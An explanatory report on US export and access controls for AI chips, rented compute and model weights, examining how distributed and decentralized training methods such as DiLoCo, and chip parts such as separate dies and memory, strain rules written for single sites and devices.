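# Export and access controls for distributed AI computing and separable model parts

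## What do AI export and access controls cover, and why does dispersal matter?

Export and access controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are government rules on who may buy, rent or receive what is needed to build and run advanced AI models. The United States has the most detailed set, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR govern dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Officials wrote these rules for things that sit in one place, such as a chip in a crate, a cluster of machines in a building or a model file on a server. Developers can now spread chips, clusters and models across many places and owners, and the rules have only begun to address this.

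The AI models discussed here each consist of a program and a very long list of learned numbers, called weights. In training, the developer finds those numbers by feeding the model text, images or other data, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly, repeatedly and often for months. In inference, the finished model uses its weights to compute an answer to a question. Both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which developers do on specialized chips called AI accelerators. The US chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), describes these as processors suited to training and inference, often with high-bandwidth memory to move the data, along with networking. A cluster is a large group of these chips connected by fast links so that they work as one machine.

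Large models are split across chips even within a single building. The H100, a widely used accelerator and a common yardstick for computing power, has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to its maker, NVIDIA. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two H100s. The H100's direct links to neighboring chips carry 900 gigabytes per second, but links of that kind only span a rack or a room, which is one reason clusters were built in single buildings.

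The official reasons for control are mainly military. When BIS (2023) revised its chip rules, it said advanced chips were critical to developing weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, because models trained on them can improve the design and use of all of these. Its stated concern was China's military ambitions. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported that by January 2025 the Commerce Department was also citing offensive cyber operations and human rights abuses. Chipmakers dispute the benefit. In the same report, NVIDIA's Ned Finkle predicted that the new rules would weaken American competitiveness and add nothing to security. BIS has cited national security both to restrict sales, in 2022 and 2023, and to ease the review of some sales to China, in January 2026.

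### Licenses and the four kinds of control

An export license is a government's permission to supply a specific item to a specific recipient for a specific use. Whether a company needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. Each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which is 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The EAR cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS reviews license applications under a stated policy. A presumption of denial means the applicant should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open.

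The four kinds of control that matter here are export rules on goods, customer checks, limits on rented computing, and security duties for model weights. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) contains some form of each. It opened case-by-case review, subject to a list of conditions, for exports to China and Macau of NVIDIA's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance.

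Some of those conditions concern the goods. The chip must stay under ceilings on performance and memory bandwidth, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test at least a sample from every shipment. For each product, the computing power that the exporter ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An authority can check these conditions by inspecting the chips and the shipping records.

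Know-your-customer checks require a supplier to find out who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Under the January 2026 conditions, the exporter must have the buyer describe its procedures for keeping military users and other barred parties from using the chips remotely. The checks matter legally because many export rules apply only where a supplier has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. Not asking does not protect the supplier, because under the newest US rule a foreign data center's failure to provide enough information is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead (National Law Review, 2026).

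Limits on rented computing apply to a service. A customer sends a job over a network to a compute provider, also called a cloud provider, and gets the results back, but the chip never moves. For years BIS advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and contrasts it with BIS's November 2026 rule, which ties a license requirement for chips to the computing that a data center provides with them. BIS (2026) presents the change as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. WilmerHale, a law firm, doubts that the agency has clear authority for all of it, since BIS had earlier backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which Congress has not passed. The more modest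 January 2026 conditions require the applicant to list intended remote users located or headquartered in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

Security duties for weights apply to whoever keeps the file. A chip has a maker, a buyer and a shipping record, but anyone with access to a file of weights can copy it and leave the original in place. Under the January 2026 conditions, a buyer that rents out its chips may not transfer weights trained on them to undisclosed users or without BIS's authorization. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set a broader duty, which according to FedScoop included security conditions for storing the most advanced models. BIS has since withdrawn that rule, so of the four kinds of control, security duties for weights have the least basis in current US export law.

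### How the rules measure a chip

BIS expresses a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that a chip processes. Accelerators can typically do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the bit length gives the same chip similar scores at different bit lengths. Some official texts write the formula as 2 × "MacTOPS" × bit length. A MacTOPS is a trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second, and each step counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. GOMSA (2026) reprinted a technical note that equates 300 trillion operations per second with 2 × 150 MacTOPS. At 16 bits, that makes a TPP of 4,800. Under the same note, the highest value a chip reaches at any bit length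 counts, and for chips that process both dense and sparse matrices, the dense figure counts.

The second point matters for the H100. NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips entries that are zero. NVIDIA's datasheet puts performance without sparsity at half. The calculation is then:

- at 8 bits: 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
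- at 16 bits: 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- at 64 bits, where NVIDIA lists 67 trillion operations and no sparsity: 67 × 64 = 4,288

The H100 therefore has a TPP of roughly 15,800, which is below the ceiling of 21,000 in the January 2026 conditions. Calculating TPP from the advertised number would give 31,664 and wrongly put the chip above the ceiling.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips that a rule counts together, so a thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million. TPP is a peak rate and doesn't measure how long the chips run. A hundred chips running for ten months can do as much computation as a thousand running for one month, if they are kept equally busy. A cap on aggregate TPP therefore limits how fast someone can train a model, and only indirectly limits how much training the model gets.

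### The rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS created the present controls on advanced chips, and on computers that contain them, in October 2022. In October 2023 it replaced the speed of a chip's links as a criterion with performance density, a measure of computing power relative to chip area, and extended the license requirements to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the AI Diffusion Rule added worldwide chip licensing and a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. In January 2026 BIS moved exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China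 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An interim final rule titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (the 2026 remote access rule) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for chips that a supplier knows will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A restricted company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights.

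### What a rule can count

Every one of these controls needs a unit, the thing to which the limit or the duty applies. There are five candidates.

| Unit | What an authority counts | Use in US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The performance of one device | ECCN 3A090; the January 2026 ceilings |
| Site | The computing power in one place | The "supercomputer" definition of October 2022 |
| Customer | What one company, with its parent, buys or rents | The headquarters test; the 2026 remote access rule |
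| Training run | The computation that goes into one model | Indirect: the January 2026 condition on weights trained on licensed chips |
| Model | A set of weights | The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, since rescinded |

When a company trains its own model in its own data center, it makes little practical difference whether a control applies to chips, sites, customers, training runs or models. The chips are at one site, which serves one customer, who carries out one training run there and stores the resulting model on the site's disks. Counting any one of these gives a fair idea of the others. Dispersal breaks this correspondence, so a limit on one unit no longer works as a limit on the rest.

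The early rules depended closely on place, as their definition of a supercomputer shows. KPMG (2022) quotes the definition as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) A room ten feet high and about 65 feet on each side has that volume. At NVIDIA's top 64-bit figure, about 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. If those chips were split evenly between linked sites in two cities, neither site would meet the definition, even if both worked on the same job.

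Later rules depend more on who the customer is. BIS guidance of May 31, 2026, which Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) summarize, confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a license for advanced chips even when it operates elsewhere. The 2026 remote access rule depends on both the customer and a broader definition of site. It measures what restricted companies receive from a single data center or from "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as one whole. On paper, this fixes the flaw in the supercomputer definition, at least for sites that can be shown to be linked.

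The rules are harder to apply to a training run split between licensed and unlicensed chips. Under the January 2026 conditions, a buyer that rents out its licensed chips must control the weights "trained on" them. The condition sets no minimum share of the training, so if those chips do a tenth of it and unlicensed chips elsewhere do the rest, the condition might cover the whole model or none of it.

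### Three cases of dispersal

People use "distributed" for several arrangements that give a regulator quite different problems.

One form of dispersal is hardware spread across many sites. For example, a developer might link its data centers in three cities to train a single model. The hardware count at each site is then misleading, but the developer still knows the total and could report it. A rule-maker needs a counting rule to determine which sites belong together before a threshold applies, and some way to verify the links between them.

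The parts can also belong to different owners. Suppose 40 universities each own 25 H100s and lend them to train one shared model. Together they supply about 15.8 million aggregate TPP, while each contributes less than 400,000. The total is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to say who should calculate it, because no university is the customer for all the chips and each may know little about the other 39. A duty that depends on a supplier's knowledge is hard to apply here unless the law places it on whoever coordinates the project. The same difficulty arises if three companies each store a third of a finished model's weights.

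In the remaining case, the parts are joined only when the model is used. For example, a hospital might keep a general-purpose base model on its own server. When a doctor asks about a scan, the software loads an adapter, a small set of added weights from a different supplier, and the two together produce the answer. The combined model exists in the machine's memory only while it produces the answer, and may never be shipped as a file. Export licensing requires an item to classify, but the only items that crossed a border were the base model and the adapter, and neither can do alone what they do together. A control on models would have to cover either the parts in advance, based on what they might do once joined, or the act of joining them, which happens on the user's own machine.

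## How well can a model be trained on hardware at many sites?

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose separate names for two ways of training a model across many sites, though both use much the same mathematics. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across physically distant clusters, as a developer with data centers in three cities might. In decentralized training, members of a community, such as universities that pool their chips, contribute the hardware and no central body coordinates the run. They class OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as distributed and give INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on machines from many contributors, as an example of decentralized training.

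Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol was fully decentralized when they wrote. Even INTELLECT-1 had an organizer, Prime Intellect. Runs like INTELLECT-1 differ from others in that many independent owners supply the chips.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to divide training among sites is by data. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains on a different share of the examples. At every step, each site uses its share to compute a gradient, a list of adjustments with one number for every weight, so the gradient is about as large as the model. The sites exchange their gradients, average them and apply the average, which keeps the copies identical. The next step can't begin until they have all finished, so the slowest site or link limits the speed of the whole training run.

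Training a model across many chips works well inside a data center, where the chips exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Pluralis, a company that works on decentralized training, estimates in its argument for the approach, *Decentralized Training Looms*, that internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than links within a data center. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second to DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion weights trained in roughly 235,000 steps. At that speed, each exchange of updates would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

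### Training with fewer exchanges

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for H steps, for example 100, and ends with slightly different weights, θₘ for site m.
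3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M, where M is the number of sites.
5. All sites apply the average to θ in an "outer update", and the next round starts from the result.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites finish at 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting that from 1.00 gives 0.92, the average of the two sites' weights. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so if earlier rounds lowered this weight too, the outer update lowers it by more than 0.08. Douillard and colleagues found that this produced much better models than plain averaging. According to Epoch AI, they could let sites work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance.

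To illustrate the savings, suppose a model has 10 billion weights at two bytes each, so a full update is 20 gigabytes. The sites have links of 1 gigabit per second in each direction, and 100 steps take 38 minutes of computing, about INTELLECT-1's pace. In each exchange, a site sends one update and receives the average at the same time.

| Exchange | Data each way per 100 steps | Transfer time | Share of time spent computing |
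|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2,000 GB | 4 hours 27 minutes | 12% |
| Every 100 steps | 20 GB | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 93% |
| Every 100 steps, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 5 GB | 40 seconds | 98% |

Most of the gain comes from exchanging less often, but compression matters more on slow connections. At 60 megabits per second, the compressed exchange takes 11 minutes, and the site still computes 77 percent of the time.

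Compression has a limit, though. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested compression on a model with 2 billion weights. Rounding the differences from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by 0.09 percent, but rounding them to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent and ruined the model.

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, is one of two later versions of DiLoCo designed to reduce waiting. In the original, the link between sites sits idle for the whole round and then carries everything at once. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them in turn. With 24 fragments, each site training the 10-billion-weight model would send a little over 0.8 gigabytes at a time. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit and put in the merged version a few steps later. Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo with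 4-bit compression needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps the sites in step, so one failure can hold up all of them. Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, has a central program called the synchronizer, which merges whatever fragments have arrived. It can proceed with a single site's contribution, but normally waits briefly for others as long as no computing time is lost. It weights each contribution by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the site has processed since the last exchange, multiplied by the number it processed per step. A site that has been offline for a long time rejoins by copying the state of a healthy one. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, so a count of AI accelerators would not include the machine that connects the sites.

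Douillard and colleagues compared this method, using eight separate groups of chips, with ordinary training of the same models. The model with 9 billion weights averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 with ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. The two smaller models also lost one or two points on images. The method nearly matched ordinary training, but the runs were small, and the largest of the three took less than 10²² operations.

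In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, Decoupled DiLoCo did useful work 88 percent of the time. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the method (Douillard 2026), compares this with 27 percent for a conventional training system that cannot continue without its failed parts. A system that can continue, which is the fairer comparison, reached 58 percent in the same simulation.

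### Linking large data centers

Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard describes that bandwidth as achievable with existing internet connections between data centers. The run was about as fast as one with all the chips in the same data center. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower. Douillard and colleagues call that comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

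The same team mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run, and in other tests added and removed groups of chips during training. A rule-maker may therefore have no fixed total of hardware to count for a model, and counts taken on different days of the same run could differ severalfold.

A company with enough money can also skip the low-communication methods and build faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes such a design, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed training. It assumes 23 data centers beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts, more than any single American power plant can supply. They would train a model with 72 trillion weights, using 5 × 10²⁸ operations over 100 days and synchronizing after every step.

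The design works because the steps are large. Epoch AI estimates that such a run could usefully process 1.1 billion tokens per step, so it would need about 1.8 million steps, each lasting just under five seconds. An exchange of up to a quarter of a second adds at most 5 percent to the training time. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 kilometers of fiber, and sending the update takes roughly another 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

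This estimate is theoretical, and it is sensitive to the step size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. If the largest useful step were half as big, the sites would have to exchange updates twice as often. The power plants are examples and may not have enough spare capacity. The $410 million covers fiber and switches but not the work of getting permits across many states. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, and to spread out mainly above 10 gigawatts.

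Some companies have already distributed training on a smaller scale. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. The low-communication methods would make such links even cheaper. Nobody has shown that the hundredfold saving holds at the scale of Epoch AI's design, but if it did, the network would need less than a third of that transatlantic cable's capacity.

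### The record over the internet

Decentralized runs are much smaller than conventional ones. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per weight per token, two to produce an output and four to work out the corrections to the weights. The table gives this estimate for the main runs over the internet and for three conventional models. The sizes, token counts and scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for all the models on the same tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25.

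| Model | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Hardware | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 machines, over the internet | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants, over the internet | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants at a time, over the internet | 67.1 |
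| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Central cluster | 41.7 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | Central cluster | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Central cluster | 65.6 |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo, with 100 local steps between synchronizations and 8-bit compression. Only approved contributors could join the run, which used up to 112 H100s, or about 1.8 million aggregate TPP. After every 38 minutes of computing, the machines spent 8.3 minutes synchronizing according to Lidin and colleagues, or 7 according to Epoch AI.

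Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators could help train Covenant-72B. The company Covenant AI coordinated the training over a blockchain that rewarded contributors. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then uploaded a compressed update. A validator program checked samples of these updates to see whether they reduced the model's errors, and chose which to include. Each round included updates from an average of 16.9 participants, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Nobody approved participants individually, but Covenant AI chose the data and the model's design and changed training settings during the run.

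Participants compressed their updates far more than in INTELLECT-1, sending only 64 of every 4,096 numbers and rounding each to 2 bits. Two-bit rounding had ruined the model in Google's test, but here each participant recorded what it left out and added most of it to its next update. For the 10-billion-weight model in the worked example, each update would be 0.27 gigabytes, including 12 bits to mark each number's position, instead of 20 gigabytes.

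Exchanges took 70 seconds on average, so the participants were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. Lidin and colleagues say this was possible over ordinary internet links, with each node's download speed limited to 500 megabits per second. That seems inconsistent with their other numbers. By the method just described, one update to the full model is about 2 gigabytes, and each participant has to download the updates of all the others. At 500 megabits per second, this would take at least eight minutes. The numbers are consistent if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips, for a total of 4 gigabits per second. Many data centers have connections that fast, but few homes do.

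Covenant-72B did slightly better than both large conventional models on MMLU. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3. After further training for conversation, it scored well below K2 on school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0) but higher on harder competition problems (26.3 against 19.1). These comparisons are weak evidence of how much training across many sites lowers quality, because the models learned from different data. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and developers have since found better training data. INTELLECT-1 did clearly worse than LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained with 40 percent more compute. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU.

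In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described their run, Covenant-72B, as the largest decentralized one to date. Epoch AI had estimated that earlier runs used up to 6 × 10²³ operations, which would be more than Covenant-72B used, but the token count in the table implies only about half that for Consilience. Epoch AI's figures imply that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B. The compute used for frontier training was growing about fivefold a year, so the gap to the leading models of late 2026 is probably wider.

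### Why reinforcement learning and inference disperse more easily

The runs in the table are all pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which they have the model attempt many problems, score the answers automatically, and adjust the weights to make the better answers more likely. Most of the chip time goes into generating the attempts, and the machines that do this don't need to exchange data with each other. Each one needs a fairly recent copy of the weights and sends back text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is a few tens of kilobytes, while an update to a model with 32 billion weights is 64 gigabytes.

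The copies can also be slightly out of date. According to Epoch AI, developers often let them fall two to five updates behind, so the machines can keep working while new weights are in transit. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes helped retrain an existing 32-billion-weight model. The machines writing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights.

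Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether this was caused by training across many sites or by a problem common to reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger reinforcement learning run.

Inference is even easier to distribute if each site can hold the whole model. Users' questions are independent of one another, so a provider can run copies in a hundred cities without synchronizing them.

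If a model is too large for any one site, each site can hold some of its layers and pass intermediate results to the next. A conventional language model produces one token at a time, and every token has to pass through all the sites, so the delays add up. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, describe a different type of model that refines a whole passage in a single trip through the sites. They ran a version the size of a 76-billion-weight model on three machines connected over the public internet. This was a company's own test of how fast a model of that size could run, and the models they trained to produce text were tiny.

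### Will dispersal stay marginal?

Epoch AI thinks decentralized training is technically feasible at frontier scale but unlikely to reach that scale this decade. Companies that can afford a frontier run can also afford data centers, which train models more efficiently, so they have little reason to use strangers' machines. Smaller groups would have to find very many chips.

Training at many sites would also waste some of the compute. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one DiLoCo site to eight reduced performance as much as dividing the compute by 1.5 would. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, training at 10,000 sites would take six times as much compute as training in a central cluster. In more recent Google tests with eight groups of chips, a model with 2 billion weights was slightly worse than the same model trained conventionally after 26 billion tokens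 and slightly better after 1.3 trillion, so longer training may make up the loss. But quality fell slightly with 16 groups, and I know of no published test with hundreds.

Decentralized training may not stay marginal, because its compute has been growing faster than that of frontier training. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If those rates continue, the gap will shrink fourfold each year, and Epoch AI calculates that it would close in five and a half years.

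More recent data suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came about 15 months later, a growth rate of roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but Epoch AI's estimate of the computing speed of the network behind Covenant-72B also looks high. Epoch AI estimated 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 300 times less than a frontier data center. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 7 × 10¹⁶, more than 4,000 times less than a frontier data center.

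How large such networks could grow depends on how many owners would lend their chips. Epoch AI uses Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, as a reference point. At its peak, the project could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is a very different workload, so the figure gives only a rough magnitude. Performing that many operations in 100 days on AI chips would take about 7,800 H100s at 30 percent utilization, or nearly a thousand eight-chip machines. Covenant-72B's training used about 17 such machines at a time. The estimate doesn't account for the efficiency lost by spreading the machines out.

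Scarce chips therefore limit decentralized training more than slow links do. Low-communication methods change where the computing can happen but don't reduce the amount needed, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain relevant. Neither limit holds back large companies, which have the chips and can pay for the fiber, so rules need to cover their distributed training now. The urgency of rules for decentralized runs depends on whether they target the most capable models or any model above a fixed level of capability. Decentralized runs are unlikely to produce the most capable model in the world soon, but a fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year as chips and training methods improve.

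## How do the rules treat chips, memory and servers supplied as parts?

US controls start with chips because they are the scarce input for AI training, but several companies work on an AI chip before it is part of a working machine. A foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC first makes a die, a piece of silicon with circuits on it, to another company's design. A packaging company joins one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory and seals them into a chip. Other companies mount the chips on boards, build the boards into servers and connect the servers with network equipment. Any of these parts can cross a border separately, and a different control applies at almost every level of assembly.

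| Part | Treatment under US rules |
|---|---|
| Logic die | Presumed to be a 3A090.a chip if it is advanced, unless the maker can show otherwise |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | ECCN 3A090.c |
| Packaged chip | ECCN 3A090.a or 3A090.b, depending on TPP and die area |
| Board or server | ECCN 4A090 if it contains even one controlled chip |
| Router or switch | Outside the AI chip and computer entries |

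A server with eight H100s needs a license for China because each H100 is a controlled chip, regardless of the server's total performance. One company complained to BIS that this rule was too broad for a civilian product containing a single such chip. BIS refused to change it because a supplier could then avoid the controls on a chip by mounting it on a board. BIS also added matching paragraphs to nine other ECCNs, so that a server is still controlled if it belongs in another category, for example because of its encryption.

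A server with a hundred chips stays outside 4A090 if each chip falls below the limits, regardless of their combined performance. An older entry, 4A003, adds up performance across processors, and BIS confirmed that a computer can meet the criteria of both entries. But the older formula measures the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific computing, so it is a poor guide to AI performance.

The rules treat network equipment most leniently. In the same document, BIS explained that it never meant the chip controls to cover telecommunications equipment, and that a router or switch would stay outside 4A090 even if it met the technical limits. The equipment that connects servers into a cluster is therefore mostly free of the AI controls, though some of it may need a license because of its encryption functions. A strict control would burden hospitals and phone companies, which buy the same equipment,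 and it would be less effective now that low-communication training exists.

### From link speed to performance density

In October 2022, BIS tried to control how well chips work together. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it scored at least 4,800 on the performance measure that became TPP and also had links to other chips totaling at least 600 gigabytes per second. The theory was that a buyer could not make good use of thousands of fast chips if the links between them were slow.

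NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, versions of its A100 and H100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second and nearly all of the originals' AI computing power. BIS (2025) later reported learning that some chips outside the limits were almost as good for training as the controlled ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its v3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The October 2023 revision removed link speed from the test and added performance density:

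performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The die area used to calculate density includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced chips use, so a maker cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. A data center chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers some less dense chips.

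Density matters for designs that join many small chips. Suppose a company splits an 800-square-millimeter design with a TPP of 16,000 into eight equal chips. Each chip has a TPP of 2,000, far below the 4,800 threshold, but it also has an eighth of the area, so its density is still 20 and it needs a license. Under a limit on TPP alone, none of the eight would need one. If the company joins the chips in one package, the rule adds up their TPP and treats the package as a single chip with a TPP of 16,000.

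The protection stops at a TPP of 1,600, because BIS does not consider performance density below that level. The rule would not cover sixteen chips with a TPP of 1,000 each if they were sold separately. It needs some floor, or it would cover processors for phones and laptops. Buyers who use separate chips are also at a disadvantage, since data moves more slowly and uses more power between packages than within one. But this disadvantage shrinks as packaging and software improve, so the right level for the floor changes over time.

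### Memory sold separately

An accelerator spends much of its time fetching weights, and ordinary memory cannot deliver them fast enough. High-bandwidth memory solves this by placing stacks of memory dies beside the processor. A Chinese company that designs its own processor still needs these stacks, and until December 2024 it could import them without a license.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed this gap and required compliance from December 31 of that year. The new entry, 3A090.c, covers memory stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. HBM3, a common type, delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimeters, or about 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. BIS set the limit low enough to include every type then in production. Its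 reasons were much the same as for the chip controls.

Once a packaging company joins the memory to a processor, the test for the finished chip applies instead. The memory control therefore covers memory only as a separate part, and is aimed at buyers who already have the other parts. It is also narrower than the controls on processors. The 2026 remote access rule leaves 3A090.c out of its data center control, as Morrison Foerster point out, so a supplier of loose memory does not have to find out who rents computing from the data center where the memory ends up.

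### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

A performance limit works only if the exporter knows what the chip can do, and a foundry often has to rely on its customer for that information. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a die made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator sold by China's Huawei. Since 2020, US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei without a license. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List, its list of companies that can't receive most US items without a license.

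Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government sources put the number of dies at more than two million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C joins two dies in one package, so that would be enough for about a million of them, before any packaging losses. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million matching dies. Even the lower of these two estimates is much larger than the number of finished chips in any known smuggling case.

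### The presumption about advanced dies

In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign that a product probably needed a license. BIS explained in its January 2025 rule why this was not enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the limits. A customer can order a die just under that threshold and hire a different company to package it into a stronger chip. Contracts may forbid the foundry to open the customer's design file, and even a foundry that reads the file may find it hard to work out how the chip will perform.

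The new rule shifted the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic die, BIS presumes that it is a 3A090.a chip for data centers. "Advanced" means made at the 16/14-nanometer generation or a newer one, or with non-planar transistors. The exporter then needs a license unless it can use one of three ways out:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorized". The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, Apple and MediaTek. Authorized designers are based in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information that it passes on to BIS every quarter.
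- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list, which began with 24 names, does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

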